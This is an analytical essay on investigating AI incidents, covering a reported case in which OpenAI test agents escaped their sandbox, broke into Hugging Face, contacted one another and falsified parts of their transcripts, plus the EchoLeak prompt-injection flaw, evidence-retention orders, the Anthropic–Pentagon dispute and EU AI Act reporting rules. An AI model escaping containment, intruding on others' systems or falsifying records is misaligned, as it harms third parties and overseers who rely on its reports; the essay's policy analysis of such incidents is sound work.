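The engineers were repairing an outage, and nobody outside the company had complained yet. But they were also closing a security hole that agents had used, and NIST advises taking a snapshot first in such cases. Besides helping the later investigation, a copy of the old service could have improved protection, although the usual argument for fixing first is that preserving evidence delays protection. If someone had read the messages before the tests resumed, OpenAI might have learned that agents it meant to isolate were in contact with one another.

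### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Preserved evidence is of little use to the public unless the company hands it over. Alabama, one of the states behind the letter, announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The subpoena was issued under consumer protection law and had a deadline of 14 September. It defines the intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's own blog post, so even a prosecutor depended partly on the company's description of events.

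One of the 16 requests could make future evidence worse. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the state wants to know who at the company has ever raised a safety concern about any of its evaluations. The letter of 3 August had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, but employees who expect a prosecutor to receive their names may stop putting their concerns in writing. Alabama could have asked for the concerns first and requested names only when it needed a witness.

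California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. It accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance, and asks for court-ordered changes, civil penalties and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. The California Attorney General says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had disclosed 27 such incidents publicly.

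*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. The company also thinks California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI may well have been unusually open about the Hugging Face hack while telling the state very little about the other incidents.

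The gap between 27 and 80 also helps to justify the broad wording of the states' letter. The attorneys general could not name incidents they had never heard of, so they had to ask the company to keep the records of every earlier break-in.

California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report this incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Developers must tell the state within 15 days about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Requiring a brief, confidential notice of any break-in to someone else's systems would be a small burden and would let the state ask developers to preserve the logs while they still exist.

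### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits.

OpenAI limited the outside researchers to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. The researchers could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, whether the planned fixes were adequate or how training had produced the behaviour. A later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure fell outside the agreed period.

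The three investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than a hundred. In return, they could publish a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement. They wrote that it had removed nothing important except where their report said so. This is a clever safeguard because readers can learn whether a redaction matters without learning what was redacted.

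OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection and asked for more, the company supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a worse account and might not have known it.

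Most of the 1,300 transcripts had small gaps, and the agents had falsified minor parts of about 7 percent of them. The three researchers had far too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents doing the analysis made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The researchers say they could not rule out that the analysis was deliberately misleading. A model from another developer could have checked some of the work, though OpenAI would have had to give it access to the transcripts.

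OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August, the same day the researchers published their 91-page one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company's report also covers events before the attack and in the days after it. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking it. Readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the days after 13 July.

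### Who should set the questions?

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the NTSB, the agency that investigated Waymo's school bus incident, and suggested legislation to require such access after sufficiently severe incidents.

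The researchers were much more positive. They thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions. That is a reason to discount some of their praise, though they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

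I think the critic is right about the scope. The company can reasonably ask investigators to protect trade secrets, and a narrow first report can give the public basic facts quickly. But OpenAI ruled out the questions that could have embarrassed it most, such as whether its safeguards and response were any good. Someone other than the developer should decide what an investigation covers.

Shortly before OpenAI admitted the researchers, METR listed what a full investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which readers can compare with what OpenAI provided.

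| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
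| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |

METR would also like to see ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data and checks whether the behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Outside investigators couldn't run the research model, which was a serious limitation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model meant harm, and that researchers who looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Investigators can test such explanations by changing one condition at a time, for instance by giving the model a task it can solve and seeing whether it still cheats. They can't do this with a transcript, which records only the conditions that occurred. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the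 model either, which was sensible in the first weeks. It could later unlock a copy on an isolated machine for a fixed set of tests, with outsiders present.

### Which records explain a failure

Most incidents with agents will be much smaller, and few will justify a visit from METR. Ezell and colleagues offer more general guidance on which records developers should keep. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

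Which records are useful depends on what caused the incident. The user's prompt and the web pages an agent read can reveal a problem in the situation, but not a fault in training. A change log can show that a recent update introduced a fault, but it doesn't include what a user asked for. The agent's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as times and version numbers help with every kind of cause, so a developer with limited storage should keep these longest.

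EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the written reasoning is valuable. Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's email, and an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made it reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders still can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised it as suspect and obeyed anyway. Developers would address the first fault by separating the user's words more clearly from everything else the model reads, and the second by changing how the model makes decisions. The written reasoning could help investigators tell which fault occurred, although it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

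### Investigators who are already there

The researchers arrived at OpenAI sixteen days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. Since then, two developers have arranged for outsiders to be present before an incident occurs.

Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

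Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger on publication, where a delay can matter a lot if other companies are running systems with the same fault. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so it depends less on one group's judgment. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, but gives them less access and narrower publication rights.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its examiners, while METR has to criticise both companies and still keep their goodwill. Still, someone who already knows the systems and the staff can ask for a copy of a log on the day of an incident, which would have been very useful on 6 July.

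### Keeping chats that users had deleted

In the Hugging Face case, preserving the agents' records exposed few private conversations. An order to preserve a chatbot's records can affect many more, as an order covering ChatGPT did in 2025.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to keep, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. This applied even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

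The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most software developers using OpenAI's models in their own programs. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing, so it affected almost only ordinary users, who couldn't negotiate such terms. OpenAI didn't publish an explanation for these users until early June, so for about three weeks many people were deleting chats without knowing that the company was keeping them.

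Two users tried to intervene and failed, and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge in June. On 9 October, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI did not have to erase what it had already saved for the case, but it had to keep preserving data from accounts the news organisations had identified.

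The dispute then turned to handing over chats. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the retention order. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case. Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, since people often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in enough detail for someone who knows them to recognise them.

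The worry about deletions was legitimate, because if the people who copied articles were also the ones who deleted their chats, the surviving logs would understate the copying. But the court could have tested this with a random sample of the chats users were deleting. A sample is enough to estimate how often something happens, so the court didn't need every deleted conversation from hundreds of millions of people.

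After an injury, investigators usually need particular conversations instead of a sample, and those can be just as small a set. In the pharmacy case, the developer would need to keep that morning's sessions and the old instruction, but not every question customers had asked that year.

Ezell and colleagues propose a sensible default for agents. Developers would store complete logs for a limited period, then keep the relevant ones longer if an incident calls for investigation. They could also keep records longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. When their paper appeared, Anthropic similarly kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its policies. Such a default would not preserve evidence of a harm that nobody notices for months, but keeping everybody's chats for years to cover that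 possibility seems excessive.

### The European order on Grok

After people used Grok on the social network X to make sexualised images of women and children, the European Commission ordered X on 8 January 2026 to retain all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year. The order extended an earlier one about X's recommendation algorithms. Later that month, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act.

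An order that covers one product and has a fixed end date is easier to justify than an open-ended order that covers nearly all of a company's users. Internal documents are also the right place to look for what X knew about the risk and when. But "data relating to Grok" could include people's prompts and the images themselves. Some of those images are illegal to possess and depict victims who want them gone. X should remove them from public view at once and seal any copy it has to keep as evidence, so that only the authorities can access it.

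The order did not prevent X from fixing Grok. Within a week, X announced new restrictions on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Leaving the function unchanged to preserve evidence would have been indefensible. To judge X's conduct, though, the Commission needs to know how Grok responded before the change. Internal emails can't fully show that, so the Commission would need a working copy of the earlier version.

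## Systems the developer cannot reach: Claude in the Pentagon's networks

In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its Claude models in the middle of a military operation. The department was objecting to a possible action, unlike Tesla's banned owners and the people who missed GPT-4o, who objected to what a developer had already done.

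American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could neither see how the Department used the model nor enforce the terms by technical means.

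In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for new terms that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and by 4 March it had received notice that Hegseth had excluded it under two procurement laws.

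Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during "ongoing warfighting operations". He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) mentions media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

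Michael's better example came from a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander who needs a company's permission during an operation depends on that company, even if it has no remote switch. Anthropic later offered contract language giving up any veto over operations.

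### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave the company's first detailed answer in a court filing, which AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quoted on 20 March. He wrote that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff can't log in to the Department's systems. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, added that the company can't send a deployed model any change that the Department hasn't approved. Anthropic engineers with security clearance could work on a deployed model only if the Department gave them access and supervised them.

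Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Department or its main contractor, and that copy then stays the same. Nobody can update it the way Tesla updates a car. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud companies and the Department first test the new model on prompts that resemble real work, comparing its answers with earlier baselines and with what people would say. The Department decides whether and when to deploy it.

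The government produced no evidence against this account in the California case, and by the summer it had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door. Anthropic clearly has the better argument on the accusation that it could access a running system.

### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found no basis for expecting sabotage and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

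Anthropic lost under the second law when two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, criticises this reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It points out that "deny" now means only declining to allow something, so a supplier that openly enforces its licence terms can count as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson made much the same objection in her dissent.

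The majority also addressed the missing kill switch. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department can't rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". This is a fair point, because an army that never replaces its models will fall behind, and every replacement brings whatever the developer has trained into it. Testing helps, but testers try only a sample of situations, and a model might refuse an order in one they didn't think of.

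That risk differs from the one in Michael's memo, though, because it arises before delivery and applies to any supplier of AI. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin added that the Department controls when it deploys future versions, so it can keep the old one running while it examines the new one.

The appeals court also relied on occasions when Claude had refused requests from government users. Judge Lin's order describes one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The incident shows that built-in restrictions can obstruct legitimate work, and why a customer might want a developer that can help.

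Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The Department is entitled to avoid such a vendor. Anthropic never disputed that, and had offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to supply the military after the Department cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract. An ordinary change of supplier would have given the Department much of the certainty it wanted, although it also wanted to keep Claude out of its contractors' work.

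The exclusion under the second law still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

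### When a model fails out of reach

If Anthropic can't sabotage a running copy of Claude, it can't patch, inspect or stop one either. Suppose an intelligence unit uses Claude to summarise intercepted messages, and the model starts attributing one man's threats to another man with the same name. Anthropic wouldn't know that anything was wrong. If the same error happened in ChatGPT, OpenAI could read the conversations and change the system prompt the same night, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

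The Department, or the contractor that runs the platform, would have to stop the system. In one respect they are better placed than Anthropic, because they know which operations depend on the summaries and what would happen without them. But the analyst who notices an odd report may assume it is a one-off mistake and may have no authority to shut the model down.

They would also have to investigate. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. The scores could help find suspicious requests, but investigators would need the full logs, including the intercepted messages, to explain why Claude confused two people. They have one advantage over anyone studying GPT-4o's flattery, because the copy that failed stays unchanged until the Department replaces it.

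The repair would need both Anthropic and whoever runs the platform. The operator can probably change Claude's instructions, cut off the task that went wrong, or return to an earlier model if it kept one. Only Anthropic can train a corrected model, which the Department must then test. This will probably take much longer than the 24 hours OpenAI needed for its rollback, so the operator's temporary measures matter more.

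Control by the customer also means that the customer, rather than the developer, can hide a failure. In the Benavides case, Tesla held the crash data and was the likely defendant. Here the Department would hold the logs, and it would have to explain the mistake if soldiers raided the wrong man's house because of a confused report. Secrecy rules would make the logs even harder for his family to get. Someone with clearance who doesn't answer to the unit involved, such as the Department's inspector general, should be able to read the logs.

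### What the contract has to settle

In its April brief Anthropic listed alternatives to a ban, including acceptance criteria (conditions a model must meet before the customer takes it) and operational controls for particular uses. The appeals court held that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to working through every use of Claude. Other customers that run models inside their own networks, such as hospitals and banks, will still have to agree on such terms. Four matters need settling before anything goes wrong:

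- The customer decides whether to install each new version, and the developer explains what has changed and whether the change fixes a danger. A customer that turns down an urgent fix should record why and accept responsibility for the result. It should also keep the old version, both to fall back on and to test.
- The customer keeps logs on its own machines, complete enough to reconstruct a failure, and suspends automatic deletion after an incident. An auditor with clearance could use the same logs to check that the customer respects the agreed limits, which Anthropic currently has to take on trust.
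- The customer reports serious failures to the developer within a few days, if possible with an invented example that produces the same fault without revealing secrets. If that isn't possible, cleared engineers can look at the system on site. The developer in turn warns the customer about faults it finds elsewhere, since other copies of the same model probably share them.
- A named person on every shift can stop the system. The contract says which signs should lead to a stop, how the work continues without the model, and who may restart it. The developer can demand a stop and get a written answer, but can't carry one out.

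The contract also has to cover what happens during a dispute. A developer without a kill switch can still refuse to supply the next version, which may contain a safety fix. The Department had most reason to worry about this kind of leverage. Hegseth himself assumed in his order that Anthropic would keep serving the military for up to six months while it was being replaced. A better contract would require the developer to keep supplying safety fixes for a fixed period after either side ends the agreement, whatever the dispute. It would also define the permitted uses in advance, so that the military doesn't have to call the developer during an operation.

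### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three months after the designation, the Commerce Department used the power that the Pentagon had complained about. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. The order took both offline worldwide, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *After the Kill-Switch*. Anthropic publicly disputed the order's legal basis, but businesses that used the models faced disruption. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a system that now amounts to licensing in practice.

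The withdrawal lasted 19 days, less than a third of the notice period Anthropic promises before retiring a model. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 had to switch to another model or wait without knowing how long. Switching is quick only for customers who have already tested their software with a second model, ideally one from a different developer.

Anyone who can give the developer orders can use its control over customers' systems. In February Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and in June the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models. A customer that relies on a hosted model therefore has to trust the developer's government as well as the developer. This should worry foreign customers most, because they can't vote in that government's elections and may struggle to challenge it in court. A copy of either withdrawn model inside a customer's own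 network would have kept running unless the government had also ordered the customer to turn it off.

Amazon could delete a customer's book under four conditions, one of which was a regulator's order. Such an order gives the developer a good excuse, but the order may still be unjustified. The public needs to know what danger the government saw, why a narrower measure would not have worked, and what conditions would allow the models to return. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners may receive, so a worldwide withdrawal needs more explanation than a block on certain countries.

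Anthropic kept both models, so it could at least reverse the withdrawal. That is a strong reason to suspend a hosted model rather than delete it when the danger is uncertain.

### Correcting a model that anyone can download

The Commerce Department could not have done the same to an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Technically, a downloaded copy resembles Claude in the Pentagon's networks, since it doesn't change and its developer can't reach it. But Anthropic knows its customer and can agree with it on updates and reports, whereas the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who is running it.

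Because people can choose whether to switch to a corrected version of an open-weight model, a correction works fairly well against faults that hurt the person running the model, but hardly at all against deliberate misuse. If the pharmacy chain had run an open-weight model that gave wrong doses, it would have had good reason to install the correction, provided it heard about it. Someone who uses a model to write malware will keep the version without the new safeguard.

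Modified copies are harder to correct. Many companies train an open-weight model further on their own data, and the resulting model can have a different name but the same fault. To install the corrected version, a company must repeat that training and the tests that followed it. Some companies will put this off, and their customers may not know which model they are using.

Most usefully, the developer can also publish a notice like those for car recalls. It would describe the fault, list the affected versions with their checksums, include a test that reveals the fault in modified copies, and suggest a temporary fix, such as a filter, for anyone who can't switch yet. If the fault helps attackers, the notice has to leave out details that would show them how to exploit it. The developer should also stop offering the faulty version for general download but keep a copy for researchers. Other sites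 may still distribute it, so the developer has to ask them to remove it or attach the warning.

None of this stops a determined person from using the old version. If a developer expects that a particular danger would require a recall, it has to deal with that danger before releasing the weights, or keep the model on its own servers.

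## Altering a system after a serious incident: the EU AI Act and the law of evidence

A developer and its customers can agree by contract who may change an AI system and who must keep the old version, but for some systems sold in the European Union, the law decides part of this. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and Article 73(6) restricts some changes to a system until the company has told the authorities about those changes. Other laws determine what a court may later conclude from a repair or a missing record.

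### Which systems and incidents the Act covers

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. The provider is usually the developer, because a provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it under their own name. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or deciding which emergency patients need care first. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

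Most of the systems in the earlier cases fall outside Article 73. The Act leaves cars to vehicle law and excludes military systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but under a separate article that doesn't restrict changes to the model.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

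- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "indirectly" broadly. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it to choose the wrong treatment, the resulting injury counts as indirectly caused. Serious harm to health includes any condition that requires a hospital stay, so the harm to the pharmacy customer who doubled her blood thinner would qualify. Her case would still fall outside Article 73 unless the pharmacy's chat assistant was a high-risk system, which it may well not have been. For fundamental rights, the Commission wants reports only of significant interference on a large scale.

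### How long a provider has to report

The general limit for reporting a serious incident is 15 days. It falls to ten days if someone has died, and to two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The latter is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states.

These are outer limits. The text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires a provider to report immediately after establishing that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. A provider that doesn't yet know what went wrong can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

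The start date for these time limits is less clear. They run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident, but the Act doesn't specify when the deployer's knowledge counts. A developer should therefore count from the day the deployer found out. The Commission's draft expects deployers to tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

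### What paragraph 6 forbids

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the competent authorities before carrying out any investigation that involves altering the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

After a serious incident, the provider may alter the system once it has told the authorities. It may read logs, copy files and run tests on a copy without telling anyone, because none of this alters the system. The law firm Latham & Watkins correctly describes the rule in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) as a prohibition on altering the system "without informing the authorities".

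The provider doesn't need the authority's consent to alter the system, and paragraph 6 sets no waiting period. The authority must itself take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and these can include ordering a recall or a withdrawal. Requiring consent would let an official insist on seeing the faulty system before it changed, but a repair needed at night would have to wait until the authority's staff were at work.

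The provider must describe the change it plans to make, because the authorities must know of "such action". If it reports a death on Monday without mentioning a patch, it must write to them again before installing one on Thursday.

### Is an emergency patch an investigation?

Paragraph 6 restricts investigations, and an engineer who releases a patch to protect future patients isn't obviously conducting one. The EU's Medical Device Regulation supports this distinction between investigation and corrective action. It has almost the same restriction on investigations but covers corrective action in a separate rule, which requires the manufacturer to report the action in advance unless the matter is too urgent.

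There is also a good argument the other way. The AI Act requires the investigation to "include a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action". If corrective action is part of the investigation, so is a patch. A patch can also destroy evidence as thoroughly as a badly planned test.

The Commission's draft took the broader view that any change that could harm the assessment should count as an alteration. It listed software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the parts involved, as well as overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) interprets the draft the same way.

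The draft is not law, and several of its lists still end in a placeholder. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft that September and took comments until 7 November, but does not appear to have issued a final version.

A developer shouldn't rely on the narrow reading, because complying with the broad one takes one message, which someone can send while the engineers are still preparing the patch. The narrow reading would matter only in an extreme case, when the patch is the only way to stop people getting hurt and nobody has a minute to write. The developer should then deploy the patch and inform the authority straight afterwards. The Act has no explicit exception for this, and the final guidance should add one like the exception for medical devices.

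### Does Article 20 demand what Article 73 forbids?

Article 20 appears to create a conflicting duty. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities what was wrong and what it has done about it.

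The two articles rarely conflict, because Article 20 lets the provider choose among several measures. Disabling a system usually stops the harm at once and leaves the faulty version intact, as long as the engineers don't wipe its memory. The provider can then copy the system, inform the authority and install the repair on the same day.

Switching a system off can itself be dangerous. If software that balances a city's electricity supply starts making mistakes, turning it off could black out hospitals, so the engineers have to correct it while it runs. They can still save the old settings and tell the authority what they are about to change, but they may have to wait until later to copy the system's full state.

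More seriously, Article 73 doesn't require providers to keep a copy of the faulty version. A provider that tells the authority it is about to overwrite that version has complied with paragraph 6, even if it then destroys the only copy. The authority would have to react within minutes to prevent this. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but logs can't replace the version itself. The final guidance should ask providers to confirm, when they announce a change, that they have kept a working copy.

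A regulator can now order the providers of some AI systems to retain evidence. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the AI Office authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. These providers send their incident reports to the AI Office, which can order them to retain any data and documents it considers necessary to check compliance. The order resembles the letter that fifteen American states sent to OpenAI, but it is legally binding.

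### When the duties begin

Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 20, the log-keeping duties and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

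Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the change more loosely, saying that the amendment postponed "the rules on high-risk AI systems" to December 2027 without mentioning an exception for incident reports.

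Article 111 of the amended Act largely resolves this. If a high-risk system is already on the market when Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. This rule covers every high-risk system on sale in December 2026. On this reading, Article 73 has formally applied since August but won't cover any ordinary high-risk system until December 2027 at the earliest. No official source seems to have confirmed this, so a developer whose system contributes to a death before then would be wise to report it anyway. If the system is a medical device, medical device law already requires the developer to report the death.

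Older systems could stay outside the Act for years. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, as long as the design doesn't change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

After an accident, a small patch leaves an old system exempt, but a redesign that removes the cause may count as a significant change and bring in all the Act's requirements, including an assessment before sale. Some developers will therefore prefer the small patch. The Commission could reduce this incentive by stating that a change made only to remove a danger doesn't end the exemption.

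Once the reporting rules apply, breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

A developer may also worry that reporting an incident will count as admitting wrongdoing. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not such an admission for general-purpose models. It would help if the Commission said the same about high-risk systems.

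### Does a repair prove fault?

American courts deal with a similar worry about repairs through Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, nobody may use that step to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The main reason for the rule is that companies might put off repairs if a jury could treat them as admissions of fault. A repair is also weak evidence of fault, since careful companies improve products that were already safe.

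Tesla's emergency-light update of September 2021 shows how far the protection goes. In a lawsuit over a crash that August, the plaintiffs generally couldn't use the update to prove that the old software was defective. But if Tesla claimed that no software could have detected the lights in the dark, the court could let them use the update to show that detection was feasible. They could also use it to challenge a witness. In a lawsuit over a crash that October, the rule wouldn't apply, because Tesla sent the update before the injury.

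Rule 407 controls only what a party may prove at trial. During discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, plaintiffs can still demand the patch and the emails about it. Regulators can also ask about the patch, as NHTSA did when it reminded Tesla of its recall duties.

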